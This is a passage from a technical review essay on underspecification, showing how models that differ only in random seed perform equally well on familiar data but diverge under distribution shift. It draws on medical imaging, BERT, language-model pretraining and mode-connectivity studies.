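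D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network. Their main measure was normalised PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve adjusted for how rare the cases are. It summarises how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms. The 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the ordinary test.

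In the stress test, the researchers shifted the recorded time of day for each patient by a fixed amount. In a second version, they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Performance fell and the models differed more from one another, most of all when both changes applied. Of two networks of the same type that differed only in their seeds, one changed its risk estimates far more than the other, and most of the decisions that flipped in one network were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other. A flipped decision could mean a late or missed warning.

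Some sensitivity to these changes is reasonable. Kidney function varies over the day, and the removed tests contain real medical information, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. The difference between two seeds is harder to justify, since both models learned from the same records. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. Models therefore didn't need the clock to perform well, whereas the earlier skin-image model did need the surgical ink, if its failure really was structural.

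The evidence from this case study is limited. Five seeds per network type are too few to establish whether a model's ordinary performance predicts how it responds to the shifted clock, and the most detailed results come from a single pair of networks. The Department had also altered many values and shifted the dates to protect privacy, so the researchers consider the data suitable only for exploring methods.

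### Eyes and skin

In both medical imaging studies, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of an image network pretrained on ImageNet, changing only the random starting values. D'Amour and Heller describe both pipelines as research precursors of medical products, tested only on randomly held-out images. Medical reporting guidelines already call for external validation, testing a model on data from another setting. The results are evidence about what happens without that step, but provide little evidence about approved devices.

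The first pipeline detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs from clinics in the United States and India. The stress test used photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between the ten models on the new camera type than on the ordinary test (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

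The ordinary test set had 3,712 images and the new camera's had only 287, so sampling noise could explain some of the extra spread. The z-test was meant to address this, but may not do so fully, because it compares the two standard deviations, and random errors alone would make the smaller set's standard deviation larger.

The models' calibration is some evidence that they differ systematically. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the eyes it gives a 30% risk turn out to be diseased. Two of the ten models had nearly identical calibration curves for each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different curves for the new one. This suggests that they process images differently in a way that doesn't show up with the familiar cameras, though the comparison covers only two models.

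The second pipeline classifies skin conditions from ordinary photographs. The stratified stress test used images from the usual test set but measured accuracy separately for groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its tone and reaction to sunlight, from type I (the palest) to type VI (the darkest). The ten models differed more in accuracy on some of these groups than on the test set as a whole.

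To see how much of this was sampling noise, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation in the resulting random groups.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the variation for type IV exceeded what the shuffled groups would usually produce. That result is weak because the researchers ran four tests. If the seeds made no systematic difference in any group, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

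The medical imaging evidence is much weaker than the BERT evidence. Each BERT study had 100 models and thousands of test sentences. The imaging studies had ten models each, and their most important results depend on 287 photographs from one camera and 798 of one skin type. Findings about small groups of patients can easily fail to replicate. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) ranked groups of hospital patients by how vulnerable they were to disagreement between models, and the rankings on the validation and test data were almost uncorrelated (0.032).

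Other imaging studies have also used small test sets. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected reports of how much performance varied between random seeds on tasks such as outlining brain tumours. The standard deviations ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scales from 0 to 1, but the test sets contained 16 to 188 cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation overall on larger test sets, though perhaps not within subgroups, and call for a large experiment to test this.

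### Imaging studies since 2025

The largest recent experiment used far more models but did not test them under distribution shift. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image. They trained 50 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying only the starting weights of the last layer.

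An image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 models gave it a different diagnosis from the others. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound scans, where the choice of seed could change the diagnosis for about 78 of the 156 test scans. The ultrasound dataset was the smallest, with only 546 training images. For some chest X-rays, the models consistently gave the same wrong diagnosis.

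Whether all 50 models were equally good depends on the statistical test. Lockfisch and colleagues first compared confidence intervals for overall accuracy, and in the main experiment only two models were distinguishably worse than the best one in their group. They then applied McNemar's test, which is more sensitive because it considers the individual images on which two models differ. With this test, for one architecture on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best on the test set. Some models in that group may therefore not belong to F* under a strict tolerance.

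A closer parallel to the retina study has fewer models but does include a shift. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy on a five-level scale, using four random seeds. They trained on the public APTOS dataset and tested the models on 1,744 images from another collection, Messidor-2. Their measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large errors more than small ones.

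Kappa averaged 0.882 on held-out APTOS images, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between seeds. On Messidor-2 it averaged 0.410, with a standard deviation of 0.057, about six times as large. Sampling noise does not explain this increase, because the 95% confidence interval for a single model was only about 1.4 times as wide on Messidor-2 as on APTOS.

Depending on the seed, the models caught between 73 and 160 (16% to 35%) of the 457 Messidor-2 images with disease serious enough for referral. The model that caught 35% had caught 93% of such images on APTOS. All four models failed badly on Messidor-2, and the average drop in kappa was much larger than the differences between seeds, so a developer could not have solved the problem by trying a few more seeds and keeping the best.

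This pipeline may also be unusually fragile. Boumeshed and colleagues fed the network colour channels in a different order from the one standard for its pretraining. Leaving out a contrast adjustment on the new images lowered kappa by 0.129, about as much as the full range across seeds. They also cite another group that reached a kappa of 0.642 on the same pair of datasets with a more elaborate system. The average failure therefore depends partly on choices specific to this pipeline. The sixfold increase in spread is only a rough estimate, because it comes from one pair of datasets and four seeds.

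A network that outlines polyps, which are growths in the bowel, also varied more between seeds on new datasets than on familiar ones. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* trained the network with five seeds and scored the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.005 and 0.006 on two familiar datasets, and 0.014 and 0.020 on two new ones.

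Some other imaging models perform almost the same whatever the fine-tuning seed. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four pretrained chest X-ray models with three additional seeds each. The standard deviation of the AUC was at most 0.001 for two of the models, 0.006 for the third and 0.014 for the fourth. The variation therefore seems to depend on the pretrained model, although three seeds are too few to measure it precisely, and none of the four models was very accurate.

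The choice of stress test also affects what such experiments can reveal. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on another's, using three seeds for each of three architectures. They also checked whether performance on artificially altered images from the first manufacturer could predict the real change in performance. The correlation with the real change was at most 0.30 for simple alterations, such as to brightness, contrast or sharpness, but 0.93 when a generative model made the images look as if they came from the other manufacturer's scanner.

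These correlations combine different seeds, architectures and directions of change, so they do not measure how well either method ranks models that differ only in their seeds. They are still a reason for caution about applying results from artificially corrupted photographs to hospitals. The generated images also had limits. Stammel and colleagues had to train the generative model on images from both manufacturers, and it underestimated how much performance fell in a similar experiment with mammograms.

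## Is the divergence real, and does it shrink in larger models?

The medical imaging results are weaker because the test sets were small, and chance could explain some of the divergence in any experiment that compares scores across seeds. A sceptic could also point out that accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data very well, and that most of these experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards.

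### Luck on a finite test

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives a way to separate luck from real differences between models. If a developer runs the same pipeline many times and tests every model on the same n examples, the variance of the scores is the test-set variance. A user cares more about the variance of the models' error rates on the whole distribution that the examples came from, which Jordan calls the distribution-wise variance.

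Let ε_i be the share of runs that get example i wrong. If errors on different examples were independent, each example would behave like a biased coin, and the variance of the test-set error rate would be

(1/n²) Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i).

Any variance beyond this means a run that fails on one example is more likely to fail on others, as we should expect if some models are really worse than others. Jordan proves that the excess variance, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the distribution-wise variance.

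He trained 60,000 copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, close to the 0.145 that independent errors alone would have produced. He estimates that the standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points. As a simpler check, he split the 10,000 test photographs in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points, so a developer who kept the best-scoring run would have gained almost nothing.

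This only holds for networks that have finished training. When Jordan stopped after four passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and he estimates that real differences between the networks had a standard deviation of 0.52 points.

Jordan also fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset of sentence pairs for recognising paraphrases. For BERT-base, the smaller model, the standard deviation fell from 0.80 points on the test set to an estimated 0.21 on the underlying distribution. For BERT-large it only fell from 2.24 to 2.08. The larger model's variation was therefore mostly real, but it isn't evidence of underspecification, because a developer would notice the bad runs by checking held-out accuracy. Accuracy on the ordinary test could differ by more than 15 points between runs, which Jordan attributes to "pathological instability"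 in training. The BERT-large models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI didn't have this problem, since their MNLI scores were all within about one point of each other.

The results are different under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and estimated the distribution-wise standard deviation of their accuracy on five test sets.

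| Test set | Relation to the training data | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same source | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | New sample meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | Shifted | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted | 0.257 points |

The runs classified ordinary photographs almost equally well, but there were real, though small, differences between them on the shifted sets. Jordan calculates that 50 runs would typically include a pair more than one point apart on the sketches. D'Amour and colleagues found much larger differences on heavily pixelated photographs, where the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

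The same formula confirms that the BERT runs really differed on HANS. Because ε_i(1 − ε_i) is at most 1/4, independent errors on 1,000 sentences of one construction would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. That is far too small to explain the range of 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps.

Chance may, however, explain much of the variation in MNLI scores. On average, two runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the MNLI examples, so independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.19 points. The scores of 100 runs would then typically span up to 0.9 points, and the actual range was 1.2 points. The models may have been even closer in quality on MNLI than their scores suggest, which would make the contrast with HANS greater.

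### A tight line through many models

A more serious challenge is that a model's out-of-distribution accuracy can often be predicted from its in-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted the first accuracy against the second. After a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, 0.997 for one remake of CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

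Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some of these shifts, a fixed curve predicts, to within one percentage point, the accuracy after the shift of any model trained in the ordinary way. If every shift were like this, developers could choose the model with the best held-out accuracy.

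But R² can be high across many different models even when models with the same in-distribution accuracy differ widely out of distribution. Suppose a set of models has in-distribution accuracies spread evenly between 40% and 95%, and each model's out-of-distribution accuracy is ten points lower, plus or minus a random deviation with a standard deviation of one point. The variance along the line is 55²/12, or about 252, and the deviations add 1, so R² is 252/253, or 0.996. Yet 100 models with exactly 80% in-distribution accuracy would typically range over about five points out of distribution, and we couldn't tell which was best from their in-distribution accuracy. R² is high here mainly because the sample includes both very good and very bad models.

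The R² between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was 0.996 across the 219 models that Miller and colleagues tested, but less than 0.01 across 1,000 ResNet-18s that Jordan trained with different seeds. These results are compatible because Jordan's models all sit at practically the same point on the line that Miller and colleagues fitted. A tight line limits how far equally accurate models can diverge in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, so a developer loses little by ignoring the seed on a shift this mild.

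The linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. The test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so the random seed cannot be the only cause. Some of the variation may arise because images cut from the same slide look alike, which makes the accuracy estimate less precise than it would be with the same number of independent images. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with near-duplicate CIFAR-10 photographs, out-of-distribution accuracy also became more variable.

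They offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. In their model, each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. With high probability,

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The reason is that a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction any given classifier uses, so the movement hardly affects any of them. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, the relationship can break down. HANS seems closer to this second case, because its designers wrote sentences to defeat particular shortcuts that they suspected models of using. By contrast, ImageNet-V2 was an attempt to repeat the original data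 collection.

Higher in-distribution accuracy sometimes goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten Camelyon17 networks that had different pretraining seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. The pretraining seed affected accuracy on the new hospital's images even when in-distribution accuracy was similar, while the seed for the last layer mattered little. When they varied how long they retrained a single network, the models that did better on familiar hospitals usually did worse on the new one. They found the same inverse pattern, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

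Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and pooled all the pretraining seeds, the inverse pattern disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical line, because the models had similar in-distribution accuracy but widely varying out-of-distribution accuracy. They treat a vertical line as a sign of underspecification and an inverse correlation as a sign of what they call misspecification, which resembles D'Amour's structural failure. Their reanalysis shows that both can be present in one dataset. Where the correlation is inverse, choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy tends to select one that does worse out of distribution.

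*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative, and derives the conditions under which this happens for a linear classifier. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting how well models will do out of distribution. The methods failed on datasets with a strong spurious correlation between the category and some other attribute, where models are most likely to learn a shortcut.

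### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Even on a perfect line, accuracy is only an average, and two models with the same average may get different cases wrong. A result that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2021 shows how much disagreement to expect in ordinary conditions. The two-class version takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose that a share q of all runs label a certain image "tumour".
2. Assume that the runs are collectively calibrated, so that among all images with this share, a fraction q really do show a tumour.
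3. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q).
4. Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one answers "tumour" and the other does not, which also has probability 2q(1 − q).

Averaged over all images, the rate at which two runs disagree therefore equals the error rate. Two models that are both 90% accurate would disagree on about 10% of cases. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes the two rates as closely matched in practice when the ensemble is well calibrated.

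In one of Jordan's experiments, CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images, close to the 5.6% error rate of his main networks. When he gave two networks the same seed but multiplied one starting weight in the second by 1.001, they disagreed on 5.14%. Training is so sensitive to its starting point that this tiny change had almost the same effect as a new seed. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly, even though the networks were almost exactly equal in overall quality.

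Under distribution shift, the runs may no longer be calibrated, and the result then gives no guarantee. Two models that are each wrong on 40% of unfamiliar cases could disagree on anywhere from none to 80% of them and still lie at the same point on Miller's plot.

### Language models from different pretraining seeds

Size might still make the problem go away. Language models learn to predict the next word, and if they all learned the true probabilities perfectly, they would all be identical on text of the kind they were trained on. Fehlauer and colleagues measured how close models from different seeds come to this. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities p and q that two models assign to each possible next word s:

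KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) ).

It is zero when the models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 positions in held-out text, using five seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found four phases in training, which lasts 143,000 steps:

- Until about step 16, every model treats all words as almost equally likely, so the models are similar.
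- Between steps 16 and 256, the models learn how common each word is, regardless of context, and become much more alike.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use context and diverge sharply.
- After about step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest models finish about as far apart as they started.

In the third phase, the models' predictions keep improving while the models become less alike, so better average performance does not always bring agreement. The last phase supports the view that larger models diverge less. But the models were compared on text from the same source as their training data, where a better fit naturally brings them closer together, so the result does not guarantee agreement on unfamiliar inputs. Even on familiar text, models from different seeds ended up further apart on rare words than before training. They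 also differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" or "of".

The researchers found broadly the same phases when they asked the models to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. They also examined MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT-base models pretrained from different seeds. These models also diverged and then slowly became more alike, although the researchers couldn't observe the early phases because there are no checkpoints from the first 20,000 steps. All 25 models are the same size, so comparing them can't reveal whether size affects the divergence.

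The five model sizes come from PolyPythias, in which van der Wal and colleagues added nine new runs of each size to the existing one. They describe performance as largely stable, since runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. However, on two sets of science questions, the runs agreed only moderately about individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the models choose each of four options equally often, two runs with a kappa of 0.5 give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Much of this disagreement may reflect how often such small models are wrong.

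Only two of the 50 runs were clearly abnormal, both at the largest model size. Their loss jumped suddenly during training, so they are more like the unstable BERT-large runs than like equally good models that generalise differently. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of these two seeds in their sample, which probably made the largest models look less alike.

Van der Wal and colleagues also found that gender bias scores varied widely between seeds, but they suspect that small or badly written benchmarks caused the variation. Such flaws could also explain the 3.35-point range in StereoSet scores that D'Amour and colleagues found among five BERT checkpoints.

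### Models with billions of parameters

Most experiments with larger models repeat only the fine-tuning. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples of natural language inference, with three runs for each size. One training set was SNLI, an older dataset similar to MNLI. The table shows the average accuracy after training on SNLI and the reported variation between runs. It omits the two smaller OLMo2 models because their accuracy on SNLI itself varied by 2.3 and 5.0 points.

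| Model | SNLI (in-distribution) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 94.2% ± 0.2 | 78.6% ± 3.1 | 51.4% ± 1.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 94.3% ± 1.3 | 78.2% ± 6.4 | 54.9% ± 2.4 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 95.3% ± 0.4 | 82.0% ± 4.0 | 53.4% ± 3.0 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1% ± 0.1 | 86.0% ± 3.9 | 58.8% ± 5.6 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0% ± 0.1 | 84.1% ± 5.1 | 66.7% ± 2.7 |

The two largest models were almost perfectly consistent on SNLI but varied by several points on the other datasets. The variation showed no sign of shrinking with size. On HANS it grew with each increase in size within the OPT family, though the smaller models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing and so had less room to vary. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation. Also, 128 examples constrain a model far less than the 390,000 in MNLI, so these figures may overstate the variation after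 training on the full set.

Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether doing well on one out-of-distribution dataset predicts doing well on another. They measured accuracy repeatedly during fine-tuning and subtracted the part predicted by in-distribution accuracy. The remaining variation was positively correlated for some pairs of datasets and negatively correlated for others, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models. The correlations were no stronger in larger models. D'Amour and colleagues had found similarly weak relations between stress tests for BERT. In their image experiments, BiT varied less than the smaller ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs but more on photographs with altered contrast, so larger size did not consistently reduce variation.

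Van der Wal and colleagues mention one experiment that repeated pretraining at this scale. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each from a different seed, but the checkpoints were not public.

In the Greek fine-tuning experiment of August 2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the three runs were not equally accurate. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, and 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0 on the logic questions alone. The researchers trace such swings to a change in the model's default answer. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it tended to answer "unknown" instead. The researchers calculate that reliably detecting the largest effect they had measured, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per configuration, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40, which was more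 than they could run.

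## Why do equally good models extrapolate differently?

Modern neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples. BERT-base, for example, has roughly 280 parameters for every sentence pair in MNLI, which allows many different parameter settings to fit the same data.

### More parameters than data points

Suppose the right answer is always y = x₁ + x₂, but x₁ and x₂ happen to be equal in all the training data. A model that predicts c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ then fits perfectly whenever c₁ + c₂ = 2. If a new input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the right answer is 1, but the model predicts c₁, which could be any number.

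A standard way to break such ties is to choose the parameters with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent does this by default in problems like this one if the parameters start at zero. But the result depends on how the model represents its inputs. If it receives x₁ and x₂ unchanged, the smallest parameters that fit give c₁ = c₂ = 1, which is the right rule. If an earlier layer doubles x₁ first, the smallest parameters that fit give c₁ = 1.6 and c₂ = 0.4. Both models make perfect predictions on data from the training source, but on the new input the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 1.6.

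*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* contains a mathematical analysis of this effect in a random-feature model, a simplified neural network that theorists can solve exactly:

f_W(x) = θᵀσ(Wx).

Here x is a list of d numbers, and W is a table of random weights with N rows, one for each neuron. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero, and θ holds the N weights that combine the neurons into one output. Training adjusts θ but never W. The correct answers are a linear function of x, and there are n training examples. When N is at least n, many choices of θ fit every example exactly, so D'Amour and colleagues take the smallest:

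minimise ‖θ‖ subject to f_W(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example i.

For a given W and dataset, only one θ satisfies this rule, so models trained on the same data can differ only through W. As n, N and d grow without limit while their ratios stay fixed, two independent draws of W give models with indistinguishable in-distribution error. But their prediction functions are nearly as orthogonal (roughly, uncorrelated) as two functions with that error can be. They can't be completely orthogonal, because both approximate the same target.

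The researchers then moved every test input by the same small amount, in a direction chosen to harm the model with one particular random draw, W₀. That model's error roughly tripled, while the error of a model with an independently drawn W hardly changed. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs agreed with the formulas. Every model of this kind is vulnerable to shifts in some direction, which depends on its random draw.

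An adversary who knows W₀ can find that direction, but an ordinary change of camera or hospital is unlikely to match it by chance. The result therefore shows that equally good models can have different weaknesses, but not how often a natural shift would expose them. The model also never learns its own features, which is an important difference from real networks.

### Basins in the loss surface

Counting parameters exaggerates how many different models we could choose from, because many parameter settings compute the same function. If we swap two neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections, the output stays the same. A layer of 40 neurons therefore has 40!, or about 8 × 10⁴⁷, equivalent orderings. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that symmetries like this can make equivalent models appear to lie in separate basins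 of the loss surface.

Research on mode connectivity examines the paths between trained models. A mode is a low-loss setting of the parameters, and two modes are connected if some path joins them without a rise in loss. The simplest path is a straight line, which mixes the parameters of models A and B in varying proportions:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. According to *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, this often holds for networks that share an early, often small, part of their training. Earlier work on image classifiers found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network end up in the same loss basin.

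Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found exceptions among language models. They measured the loss along the line between every pair of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. A barrier is how far the loss on the line rises above the weighted average of the losses at its two ends. For each pair, they recorded the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, which also detects a bump in the middle of a dip.

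The researchers grouped the models by these gaps and found one cluster of 88 and one of 12. Lines between models in the same cluster were mostly free of barriers, while lines between the clusters tended to cross one. The researchers used only MNLI data to find the clusters, but the two also differed on HANS. On the pairs where the lexical-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, the larger cluster averaged 30% and the smaller 10%.

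Juneja and colleagues call the models in the larger basin syntax-aware and those in the smaller one bag-of-words models. But the syntax-aware models did not parse sentences reliably. They were more likely to use the constituent shortcut, since a model has to recognise a phrase or clause before it can wrongly predict that the premise entails it. The bag-of-words models did better on tests of this shortcut, probably because they had not learned enough syntax to use it.

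More training would not necessarily move a model to the other basin. The researchers also found two clusters on a second task, judging whether two questions are duplicates. During fine-tuning, some models near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. A model's basin predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did, though researchers have often linked sharpness to generalisation.

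Basins explain only part of the variation between the BERT runs. From Juneja and colleagues' reported averages and spreads, we calculate that a model's cluster accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs. Within the larger cluster, the standard deviation was 11 points. The clusters also differed slightly on MNLI, with average accuracies of 84.4% and 83.9%, and the best of the 12 bag-of-words models scored about 84.2%. A developer who kept only models above that score would have avoided the smaller basin, but would still have had little idea which of the remaining models handled syntax best.

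The two clusters are also less isolated than the word "basin" may suggest. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between them along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. Models partway along these paths did worse on the lexical-overlap pairs. The near-optimal set F* therefore seems to be connected here, though behaviour varies within it. Symmetry cannot explain the difference in behaviour, because models equivalent under symmetry would give the same answers on HANS, and the researchers found no reordering of neurons that better aligned the runs.

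In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied where in the network the difference arises. They took the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 models on lexical overlap, joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and tested the combination on MNLI. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy. Joining models from different groups also had little effect at early layers, but accuracy fell noticeably when more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model. The models therefore seem to share most of their processing and diverge near the end. The experiment left out the 80 models in between, for which the contrast might be less clear.

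The number of basins depends on the pipeline. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining. RoBERTa also did better on lexical overlap. The clusters mostly disappeared for BERT, too, when the researchers trained the final classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Training only that layer is a convex problem with no separate basins, so all the runs begin the second stage from nearly the same place. The forum post *speculative inferences about path dependence in llm* suggests calling a training process approximately path-independent if it always produces linearly connected models. Ordinary BERT fine-tuning does not meet that criterion, even though every run starts from the same pretrained network.

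### Representations fixed in pretraining

When the pretrained networks also differ, so can their representations, the internal patterns of activity by which a model encodes its inputs. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied the consequences in an artificial world of 5,175 cities on a map, where they knew what a good representation would be. The models never see the cities' positions, only statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities, and similar statements for six other geometric tasks.

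Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models. All had six layers and differed only in their pretraining seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to find the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

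Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all in the Americas or all outside them. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from the two regions. Pretraining had included many statements relating the regions to each other, so a model that had placed all the cities on a common map could in principle do the new task with cities from both.

The final pretraining losses of all 278 models lay within a 5% band, but their out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most runs were near the bottom of that range.

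| Out-of-distribution accuracy | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| 0.205 or less | 216 |

Random guessing would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park set the lowest threshold at 0.205 because models whose pretraining never related the two regions reached at most 0.20. By that standard, 78% of the runs showed no generalisation across regions. Fine-tuning did work within regions, where the median accuracy on new examples was 0.89.

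Pretraining loss only roughly predicted out-of-distribution accuracy, with a correlation of −0.41. The tenth of runs with the lowest loss contained 2 of the 15 best models, about what a random tenth would contain. The researchers also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from earlier checkpoints that all had the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, so small differences in loss did not explain the variation.

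To compare the two kinds of seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. It accounted for 90% in another sample of seven models, but they chose those seven to include very good and very bad runs, which inflates the figure. For BERT on HANS, the pretraining seed accounted for only about a sixth of the variance.

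These results may be compatible. In Yang and Park's sample of seven, the best and worst pretrained models each scored about the same across fine-tuning seeds, while models near the 0.205 line could end up on either side of it, with one scoring anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31. BERT may be a similar borderline case for syntax. Its representation may support both the syntactic and the bag-of-words rule, so that small differences in fine-tuning determine which one it follows. Neither experiment tests this directly.

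Initial weights alone did not explain why some runs did better than others. The researchers took the initial weights and data orders of ten runs and pretrained a model with each new combination of the two. A run's original performance predicted almost nothing about how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights. The researchers trained only one model per combination, but the results suggest that a developer could not find a good set of initial weights once and reuse it.

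### Copying representations and copying outputs

Yang and Park tested whether representations cause the differences between seeds by intervening on the representations. They first added every city's true coordinates to the network's internal activity throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The gain therefore came from the correct geometry and not just from giving each city a label.

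They next copied a representation from one of the three best models, the teacher, into two poor ones. While the poor model continued training on ordinary pretraining text, an extra term in its loss penalised the squared distance between its activity and the teacher's at the fifth layer:

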